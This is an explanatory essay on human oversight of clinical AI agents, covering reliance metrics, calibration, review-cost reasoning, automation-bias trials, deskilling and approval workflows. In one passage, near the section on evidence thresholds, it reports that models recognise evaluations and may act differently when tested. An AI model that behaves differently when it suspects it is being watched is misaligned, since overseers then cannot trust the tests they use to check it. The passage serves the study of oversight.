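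Trust also fell as patients got sicker. Three-quarters of respondents said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, 47% for a deteriorating patient, and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. They may have thought that AI makes more mistakes with very sick patients, or only that a mistake would do more damage. If the agent is equally accurate for stable and very sick patients, clinicians should be equally confident in its accuracy for both, but the higher stakes are a reason to check its work more often for the sicker ones.

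The survey was small, used hypothetical scenarios and asked about software that gives advice. Only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in clinical practice. Several of the researchers worked on a trial of one such alert, and they acknowledge this could have made their framing more favorable. The results are useful for designing a rollout, but they can't show how the same people would behave when given an agent's proposals.

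Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* and found that when people report less trust in an AI, their reliance on it doesn't always fall as much. The evidence is limited. Only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. In that experiment, reported in *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), reliance fell less than trust ratings did. None of the six formally tested whether people's trust matched the AI's accuracy.

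*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, similarly found that participants' stated trust in an AI was only weakly correlated with their reliance on it. The 300 online participants were asked to imagine working in a student support office and to predict which of 15 students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. The participants weren't clinicians, were paid £3 each, and weren't told whether their answers were right, so the correlation may well be stronger or weaker in a clinic.

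Trust and reliance can differ for ordinary reasons. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the automation among the influences on behavior that are separate from trust. A cardiologist with forty orders to clear in half an hour may doubt the agent and sign them anyway. Her colleague may trust it completely and still check every dose because the hospital requires it. The colleague would report more trust on a questionnaire, but the record of their decisions would show that the cardiologist relied on the agent more.

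### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

To measure reliance, a clinic has to compare the agent's proposals that clinicians accepted with the ones that were right. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dose changes. A panel of cardiologists reviews them afterwards, without knowing who accepted which, and finds 90 right and 10 wrong.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
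| Agent right | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Agent wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong proposals that the clinician accepts, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Under-reliance is the share of right proposals that she rejects, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The two rates have different denominators, so a clinician can have high rates of both. This clinician accepts most of the wrong proposals, which are the ones that matter most, and also rejects good dose changes for nine patients.

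Her overall acceptance rate is 87%, which many hospital dashboards could report without any panel. A second clinician might have the same rate after accepting 87 of the 90 right proposals and rejecting all ten wrong ones. The second clinician's over-reliance is zero and her under-reliance is about 3%, but the acceptance rate doesn't show how she differs from the first.

Agreement also overstates the agent's influence, because a clinician may accept a proposal she would have made herself. Spillner and colleagues had half their participants answer before seeing the AI's advice. This let them measure the AI's influence by the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person changed her answer to the AI's. Asking for a first answer did not reduce over-reliance in their experiment.

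Over-reliance is hard to measure when the agent is good, because few of its proposals are wrong. If a clinician accepts six of ten wrong proposals, the observed rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. An agent that errs in 2% of cases makes only about 20 wrong proposals in 1,000, which is one reason trials of automation bias often plant errors.

The table also doesn't count actions the agent failed to propose. To count them, a panel would have to read a sample of whole charts, including those where the agent did nothing, and list what the agent should have done.

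### Can the agent's own confidence help?

A clinician could check fewer cases if the agent reliably indicated which ones it was likely to get wrong. For that, its stated confidence must be calibrated, so that about 80% of the proposals it makes with 80% confidence turn out to be right. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) wants developers to promise calibration explicitly and health systems to verify it.

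One common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, the clinic sorts proposals into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of proposals in band *b* and *N* is the total. A perfectly calibrated agent scores zero. Suppose the heart-failure agent makes 200 proposals.

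| Stated confidence | Proposals | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 88 (88%) | 7 points too confident |
| 80% | 60 | 48 (80%) | None |
| 60% | 40 | 30 (75%) | 15 points too cautious |

The error is (100/200 × 0.07) + (60/200 × 0) + (40/200 × 0.15), or 0.065. The formula treats both gaps alike, but excess confidence at 95% is worse than excess caution at 60%. Excess caution leads to some unnecessary checking, whereas a busy clinician is most likely to approve the 95% proposals with little scrutiny, and 12 of those 100 are wrong. Kelly also recommends reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence and show where each gap lies.

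An agent can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence scores are useless. If it attaches 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, its ECE is zero, but the scores don't help a clinician decide which answers to check. The overall accuracy may also average very different results across patient groups. An agent that is right 90% of the time could be right for 95% of patients with healthy kidneys but only 70% of those with weak kidneys, if the second group makes up a fifth of patients. Kelly therefore asks for calibration within patient groups, and also for evidence that the system becomes less confident when a case differs from the data it learned from.

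These methods come from models that predict a category, such as whether a scan shows a tumor. Kelly sees only emerging evidence that language models can give useful answers about how sure they are, so a clinic shouldn't assume that a percentage in the agent's message is reliable until somebody has tested it. A clinic could also repeat the assessment and, for example, send a reading to a nurse when Sentinel's urgency ratings vary between runs. This wouldn't catch readings on which every run made the same mistake.

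### When a review is worth its cost

A clinic with a good estimate of the agent's reliability still has to decide which proposals a person should review. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal contains a serious error, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *H* the harm the error would do, and *c* the cost of the review, with *H* and *c* in the same units.

Without review, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. With review, the clinic pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, which come to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. Review is the better choice when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost:

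*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of serious errors (*d*), a serious error causes 1,000 units of harm (*H*), and the burden of a review is equivalent to 3 units of harm (*c*). If 2% of proposals contain a serious error, each review prevents 0.02 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 14 units of harm on average, so reviewing is worthwhile. If only 0.2% do, each review prevents 1.4 units on average, which is less than its burden. Reviewing breaks even when the serious error rate is *c* / (*d* × *H*), which is about 0.43%, or one serious error in 233 proposals.

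The answer depends heavily on *H*, which no formula can supply. If a dangerous heart rhythm counts for 10,000 units instead of 1,000, review is worthwhile even at an error rate of 0.2%. By choosing *H*, the clinic decides how much staff time a patient's safety is worth. It should make that decision openly and involve patients, since they bear the harm from errors that the clinic's staff don't spend time reviewing.

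The rule also leaves out the loss from vetoing good proposals. If the reviewer vetoes 3% of them, at a loss of 100 units each, the break-even error rate roughly doubles, to 0.85%.

In practice *d* also varies. A reviewer may catch an obvious overdose almost every time and a subtle misreading of the history almost never. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations showing which features of a case had influenced the AI reduced over-reliance on it in easy decisions but not in hard ones. If an agent also makes most of its errors on hard cases, review is least effective in the cases where most errors occur. Suppose *p* is 2% for a difficult group of patients but *d* is only 10%. A review then prevents 2 units of harm at a cost of 3. The clinic needs a different check for these patients, such as a phone call to the patient or a repeat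 blood test, which gives the reviewer information that the agent didn't have. It shouldn't simply leave them to the agent, as the rule seems to imply.

Reviews catch errors, and they are also how a clinic learns the error rate, *p*. If it stops reviewing once *p* drops below 0.43%, it won't notice if the rate climbs back to 2%. This is a reason to keep reviewing a random sample of proposals after release, including those that the rule would leave unreviewed.

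Finally, the rule applies to one proposal at a time. A mistaken sub-goal can cause harm through a series of orders that each carry too little risk to justify a review, so reviewing the agent's plan may be worthwhile even when reviewing each order is not.

### How much evidence is enough?

A clinic that wants to stop reviewing a task needs to show that the agent's true rate of serious errors, *p*, is low, and a clean record is weaker evidence of this than it seems. The chance of 250 cases in a row with no serious error is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. After 250 clean cases, the clinic can therefore rule out error rates above about 1.2% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases approximates this limit.

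In the example above, review was no longer worthwhile once the error rate fell to 0.43%. To show that an agent's error rate is that low, the clinic would need about 700 cases without an error, so 250 are not enough. To rule out a serious error rate of one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000. A single error also makes a considerable difference, since one in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%. Sentinel missed one of the 24 emergencies in its offline test, so by the same kind of calculation, its true miss rate could be as high as 18%.

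These figures hold only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 70% of serious errors, finding none in 250 cases rules out only rates above about 1.7%. The cases must also be independent. The clinic with 400 patients could collect 700 dose changes in under three weeks, but if each patient contributes eight, those changes come from only 88 people. In the worst case, where the agent gets either all of a patient's dose changes right or all of them wrong, the clinic has only 88 independent cases, and the agent could be failing as many as 3.3% of patients even if reviewers find no errors.

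All of this evidence describes one version of the agent doing one task for one kind of patient. Kelly proposes that health systems recheck performance every year and whenever the developer updates the model or the mix of patients changes. After an update, the old record is in effect a different agent's. The clinic can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on past cases and examining every decision that differs from the old version's.

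An agent is harder to test on a new patient group because there may be no past cases to run. If only 20 of the 250 clean cases involved patients with weak kidneys, those 20 rule out only error rates above 14% for such patients. The 1.2% figure applies to the full mix of patients, so it will mislead a clinic that starts enrolling mostly kidney patients.

A new sub-goal may be the hardest change to catch. An update has a release date and a new group of patients shows up in enrollment figures, but the heart-failure agent can start holding potassium below 5.0 without notice. Its record is still evidence that it retrieves results correctly and respects the clinic's limits, but not that the new aim is good for patients, because the agent wasn't pursuing that aim when the clinic collected the evidence. If the agent logs its sub-goals, the clinic can at least count cases separately for each one and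 treat an unfamiliar sub-goal as a task with no record.

Tests before release have a further weakness, because other companies' models, like OpenAI's, show signs of recognizing a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Sentinel, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in the institute's earlier testing, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. It is less clear how much this changes what models do. Anthropic's scoring linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little indication of whether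 the model behaved better or worse as a result. These were tests of general conduct, and nobody has shown that a model doses heart drugs more carefully when it suspects a test. Still, 250 clean cases on obviously artificial patients are weaker evidence than 250 in shadow mode, where the records are real and the agent has fewer clues that anyone is grading it.

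## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). This only works if reviewers can usually spot a bad output, and the US health-quality agency AHRQ warns that their own biases can prevent them from doing so. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in AI advice and measuring how often clinicians follow the incorrect advice.

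### Three wrong answers out of six

Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran one such test in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and published the trial in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references.

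Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted a clinically significant error in the advice on three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle, but ones a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

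The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a raw difference of 11.6 points. The reported effect is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which differs from the raw gap because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other influences on the scores.

Both figures understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the advice in the flawed group was correct. If physicians in that group did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they must have averaged about 62% on the altered ones, a drop of 23 points. The drop was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

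The scores mostly reflect whether physicians reached the right diagnosis. A correct final diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible alternative or correctly cited finding earned one. The university's earlier registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the final diagnosis at most two points. The heavier weighting is reasonable for testing whether patients would be misdiagnosed, but it makes the score a weaker measure of reasoning. On the final diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%.

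The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect. It can't show whether training reduced it, because every participant was trained, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of this literature. Even so, the result is awkward for rules that rely on awareness, because these physicians had been taught to evaluate AI output critically and the errors still led them to miss many correct diagnoses. The EU AI Act, for example, requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, although an amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed its high-risk obligations for most AI in medical devices to August 2028.

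### Misled, or only left without help?

No group in the trial worked without AI. A physician who ignored every bad recommendation would still have missed the correct ones that the other group received. Some of the 14 points may therefore come from missing good advice, and the rest from being misled by bad advice. Separating the two requires measuring how clinicians perform without AI, which several other experiments did.

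| Experiment | Compared with | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists rating mammograms | Correct AI suggestions | Correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced |
| Clinicians diagnosing hospital patients | No AI | Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 61.7% |
| 10 breast-screening readers, on cancers the AI had missed | No AI | Median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% |

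Dratsch and colleagues published the first of these in 2023. They told radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

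Sánchez cautions against applying these figures to real clinics. A system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so in routine screening.

The study of hospital patients by Jabbour and colleagues provides clearer evidence of harm. Clinicians who saw predictions from a systematically biased model, one that erred in a consistent direction, were right less often than they had been without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI advice also made them less accurate than they were without AI.

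The breast-screening study is the most relevant to agents because the AI's error was an omission. The software failed to flag a cancer, and readers who could often find it on their own overlooked it. They apparently took the absence of a prompt as evidence that there was no cancer. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But a heart-failure agent makes the same kind of error when it fails to propose a needed potassium test, and its reviewer may be just as ready to assume that no test is needed.

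### Machines and other bad advisers

When wrong AI advice leads physicians to worse diagnoses, the cause may be the wrong information itself rather than a bias specific to machines. A false laboratory result or a mistaken referral letter would probably worsen their diagnoses too.

An earlier experiment supports this reading. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same incorrect advice but said it came from an AI system in some cases and from a human expert in others. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount either way. The trial in Pakistan had no group that got its errors from a colleague, so participants there might have been misled just as much by a human.

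The answer also depends on what "automation bias" means. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophy article, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without looking at readily available contradicting evidence. In the strong form, she follows it despite having seen that evidence. A cardiologist who signs a dose increase without opening the laboratory results shows the weak form, which resembles ordinary negligence. One who sees that the potassium is 5.7, above the clinic's limit of 5.5, and still signs because she assumes the agent's recommendation is justified shows the strong form. A diagnostic score doesn't distinguish these cases, although the first cardiologist may need more time and the second needs better grounds for trusting her own judgment.

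People's tendency to follow an agent's bad advice is a problem for a clinic even if they follow a human expert's bad advice just as readily. A colleague who misreads potassium trends affects the patients she sees, while an agent that misreads them affects all 400 patients in the clinic and presents the mistake just as fluently every time. But if people are no warier of human experts, warning staff about machines will probably do less good than giving them information the adviser didn't have.

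Staff could check some of the agent's tasks more closely than others, for instance by scrutinizing its dose increases but trusting it to retrieve past results. But errors can also start in a task that seems safe. The wrong entry about the potassium supplement came from reading an old letter, a task staff might well have left to the agent.

### People also reject good advice

Clinicians also often fail to notice when the AI is right. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians benefited so little from using it. They may have prompted it badly, or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

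Later trials are more favorable to AI assistance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2025 trial in which physicians using GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Neither showed that physicians with AI automatically do better than the AI alone. A *JAMA* essay described in Medical Economics partly attributes this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the topic found this tendency, and it was strongest among highly trained experts.

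In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. They also kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right.

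Physicians therefore lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, mainly because the AI was right much more often than they were when the two disagreed. The imbalance would probably be larger with a better agent. In a clinic, though, the 17 cases of accepted bad advice could still do more damage than the 61 cases of rejected good advice, because those 17 patients would have received the right care without the AI.

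### Explanations and citations

Visual explanations of a biased model's predictions did not clearly improve clinicians' accuracy in a study by Jabbour and colleagues, though developers often offer explanations as a way to help clinicians catch bad reasoning. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy with the biased model was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them. The difference was small enough to be chance. With the standard model, clinicians were 2.9 percentage points more accurate than when working alone, and 4.4 points more accurate when explanations were added, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

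Many explanations of an AI's prediction are calculated separately, after the prediction, and only approximate what the model did. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. An explanation can therefore persuade a clinician without helping her judge whether the AI is right. *AI Consilium* cites another study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

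Citations look more promising, because a physician can check the answer against its sources. In the dermatology study, the AI's answers were correct 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question thought at least one source supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But apparent support also made physicians less careful, as these figures show.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
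|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, so the true percentages could be quite different. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign the sources at random. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, and someone already half persuaded may read a vague passage as support. The figures suggest that the dangerous errors are the ones with a plausible reference attached, but they don't prove that the citations changed physicians' minds. The heart-failure agent's mistake about the potassium supplement also came with a plausible reference, a real but outdated discharge letter.

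### Warning lights

Software might point out bad recommendations that reviewers can't find themselves. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians who had some AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to anchor their expectations, and a colored signal for each recommendation.

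Three language models from different companies rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average rating determined the color shown. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that accuracy but below 100%, and green meant all three models were fully confident. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the color was green.

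Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. The score combines all six cases, so it can't show whether the signals also led physicians to reject correct advice. A red signal on a correct recommendation could easily lead physicians to reject it, and an orange one might make them spend time on cases that didn't need it. The researchers planned to compare the effect across colors, which would help show whether this happened. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the colors together, so it can't show which of them helped.

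The signals may also have looked better in the trial than they would in practice, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice and other models had a fair chance of detecting them. When a language model makes an error on its own, models trained on similar material may be prone to the same error. In that case all three would show high confidence and the light would be green. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial with errors that the model made on its own.

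### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer catches an agent's mistake by knowing the right answer, and that knowledge may fade if she rarely has to work out the answer herself. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected adenomas on the screen in real time. In one randomized trial, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

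Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four centers in Poland, in the three months before the centers introduced the AI software and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Patients in the later months might have been healthier, or something else at the centers might have changed with the season. Detection remained lower after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured ones. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts. The doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to a marker appearing on the screen, which they could perhaps correct within a few sessions.

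A study that tracked centers that never adopted the software over the same months would remove much of this doubt, but nobody seems to have done one yet. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after they had used AI. He treats the Polish result as an early signal and suggests that hospitals periodically test how staff perform without AI. Nobody yet knows how often they should test or how large a drop would be meaningful.

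The possible loss of six points is smaller than the software's gain of 9 to 14 points in two trials. A hospital that always uses the software may well find more adenomas overall, even if its doctors get worse without it. But someone whose job is to check an agent needs her unaided judgment for the cases the agent gets wrong, and better performance on other cases doesn't replace it.

### The ironies of automation

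The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article on industrial control rooms. Engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The person gets little practice at the task, yet has to step in when conditions are unusual and difficult. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which later operators won't have. Heart-failure nurses today have adjusted hundreds of doses themselves, but a nurse who trains in a clinic where the agent does it may have adjusted very few.

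Things are harder to spot when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. The volunteers were not professional screeners and were not reviewing medical orders, but clinicians who review an AI's orders are also looking for something rare.

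The heart-failure clinic with 400 patients reviews about 53 dose changes each working day. If the agent gets 10% of them wrong, a reviewer sees about five errors a day and stays alert. At 1%, she sees one every two days. At 0.1%, she sees about one a month, and every order she checks in between is correct.

Care can become safer even when reviewers are less attentive, if errors become rare enough. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but the number missed per 1,000 images fell from about 35 to 3 because there were so few to find. More errors can reach patients, however, if attention falls faster than the error rate. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 orders and a reviewer catches 70% of them, so 3 reach patients. If an update cuts the errors to 6 but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 40%, 3.6 reach patients, slightly more than before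 even though the agent makes 40% fewer errors.

One countermeasure comes from airport security, where software sometimes inserts images of fictitious weapons into the stream of real bags. A clinic could similarly add known bad proposals to the review queue, which would keep reviewers in practice and measure how many errors they catch. The system would have to prevent any planted order from reaching a patient, and reviewers would spend time on cases that aren't real.

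### False alarms and full queues

Too many warnings can also dull attention. Epic's sepsis model was running in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone outside the company evaluated it. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that about 88% of its alerts were false and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A nurse who ignored most of these alerts would usually have been right, but would have had no way to know about the missed cases, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time.

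Override rates are as ambiguous as acceptance rates. A high rate may reflect careful review or alert fatigue, and a low one may only mean that the screen makes disagreeing awkward.

Reviewers also need time. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. People skip independent checks most often when they are already busy. Most of the experiments above gave participants a few cases and nothing else to do. An editorial published with the study by Jabbour and colleagues warned that ordinary time pressure would probably make the errors worse.

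AI-drafted clinical notes give some idea of the reviewer's workload. In a simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so forty drafts would take three hours. Human review is worthwhile. In another study it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a clinician editing a note has usually just seen the patient and can check the draft from memory, while a cardiologist reviewing an agent's order may not have seen the patient for weeks.

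Invented details are easier to catch than missing ones, because to notice an omission a reviewer has to think of something that isn't in the draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. The auditors also found omissions in six drafts. Physicians writing up those cases without AI left out the same item 58% of the time, so most of the omissions were probably minor.

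Experiments may also exaggerate how readily physicians copy AI in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers did no better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence about whether the physicians would have noticed a serious error, because the researchers didn't plant any.

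### Reviewing twelve weeks of decisions

In nearly all of these experiments, a clinician sees one case and one piece of advice, then gives one answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies have used fixed written cases. It tests advice that arrives while the physician is still questioning a patient. This is closer to real practice, but the consultation still ends with one set of decisions.

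Reviewing an agent's work is a different task. A mistaken note from week two may have shaped a dozen sensible-looking orders by week seven, and to find the error, the cardiologist would have to doubt a note she may never have seen. Her earlier approvals also make each new order look more reasonable, and she may be reluctant to conclude that she has been signing bad orders for a month. None of the experiments shows how often clinicians would trace such an error to its source, or how many bad orders they would sign first.

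Researchers could adapt the existing methods to test this. They could give cardiologists a simulated patient whose treatment runs for 12 weeks, plant a false belief or a poor sub-goal in the agent near the start, and record the week in which each cardiologist notices. One group would see only the agent's orders, another would also see its current aims, and a third would manage the same patient without an agent. Some patients should have no planted error, so the study also measures how often cardiologists interrupt a plan that was working.

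## When should a person approve an agent's work first, and what should they see?

Reviewers miss many errors in AI advice, so a clinic needs to use their time where they are most likely to change what happens to the patient. It can ask a reviewer to approve the agent's plan before work begins, each action before it takes effect, or the finished result.

### Plan, action or result

To approve a plan, the cardiologist reads the agent's sub-goals and the order of its steps at the start, and again whenever a sub-goal changes. In the heart-failure example, she would see in week three that the agent aims to keep potassium below 5.0, and could reject that aim. She would not see whether the agent carried out the plan properly. She could approve a sound plan to "raise each drug as blood tests allow", and the agent could still misread a blood test later.

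A clinician who approves each action can stop a particular wrong dose. But she may approve a dozen individually sensible orders that serve a bad goal, and she never sees the orders that the agent failed to propose.

Approving the result works well when nothing the agent does beforehand affects the patient, as with a draft letter or an interview summary. It works badly for a 12-week course of treatment, because the patient has already taken the tablets by the time the cardiologist reviews the result. The cardiologist would learn in week 12 that the patient is still on half doses, and could correct the dose only from then on.

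The table shows the estimated review time for the clinic with 400 patients. The estimates assume five minutes to read a plan or a final result, three minutes to read a changed aim (one per patient) and two minutes to check each of 3,200 dose changes.

| What the cardiologist approves | What can still get through | Time over 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The plan and any changed aim | A dose increase based on a misread result; a message telling the patient to double her tablets | 53 hours |
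| Each dose change | The potassium aim of 5.0; a test that the agent never ordered | 107 hours |
| The result in week 12 | Any harm before week 12 | 33 hours |

A clinic can combine plan approval with review of the riskiest dose changes. If the cardiologist approves every plan and changed aim, and spends five minutes on each of the riskiest tenth of dose changes, she needs about 80 hours. That is less than the 107 hours needed for a quick look at every dose change, and it gives her more time for the decisions most likely to go wrong. The other 2,880 dose changes would take effect without individual approval, so the clinic would need reliable limits on what the agent can do alone. On Liu and Liu's scale, these changes would be delegated actions (A3) even though a cardiologist had approved the plan.

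The clinic also has to decide when a revised plan needs a new approval. An agent that adapts in real time may revise its plan several times a week, and a cardiologist who has to approve every revision would in effect be approving every action again. One workable rule would require her approval when the agent adds or drops an aim, holds back a drug for a new reason, or postpones the same dose increase for a third time. The agent could postpone an increase by a single week without asking her.

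Physicians' responsibility for treatment is another argument for involving them at the planning stage. The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). In their view, AI can't take over weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome. A cardiologist can do this when she decides whether a woman who lives on the third floor should aim for the full beta-blocker dose, but she has little chance to do it when the eighth prepared prescription reaches her queue.

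The German physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* also thought the right amount of autonomy depends on the task, its context and the possible consequences. That is a reason not to use one approval rule for everything the agent does.

### Guardrailed AMIE

Google has tested a form of result approval in which the patient gets no diagnosis or treatment advice until a physician has reviewed it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, a restricted version of Google's research system for medical conversations, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer).

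A dialogue agent interviews the patient by text. It first asks about symptoms and medical history. After each answer, it updates a summary and decides whether to keep asking. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to help tell them apart. It then shows the patient its summary, asks for corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

Reading the summary back to the patient can bring out something the agent missed. In one published transcript, an actor playing a woman with stomach pain answered the agent's questions, heard its summary and only then mentioned that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds. This can be a sign of bleeding, and the agent hadn't asked about it.

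Before any reply reaches the patient, a second agent checks it for individualized medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn. Individualized advice is hard to define. Three medical students who labeled earlier AMIE conversations agreed on about 80% of turns. In one test conversation, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings, which is arguably advice.

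After the interview, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It writes the subjective and objective parts first, bases the diagnoses and plan on them, and then drafts a message to the patient.

A physician later reviews the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on a web page called the clinician cockpit. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight because the physician doesn't have to be present during the interview.

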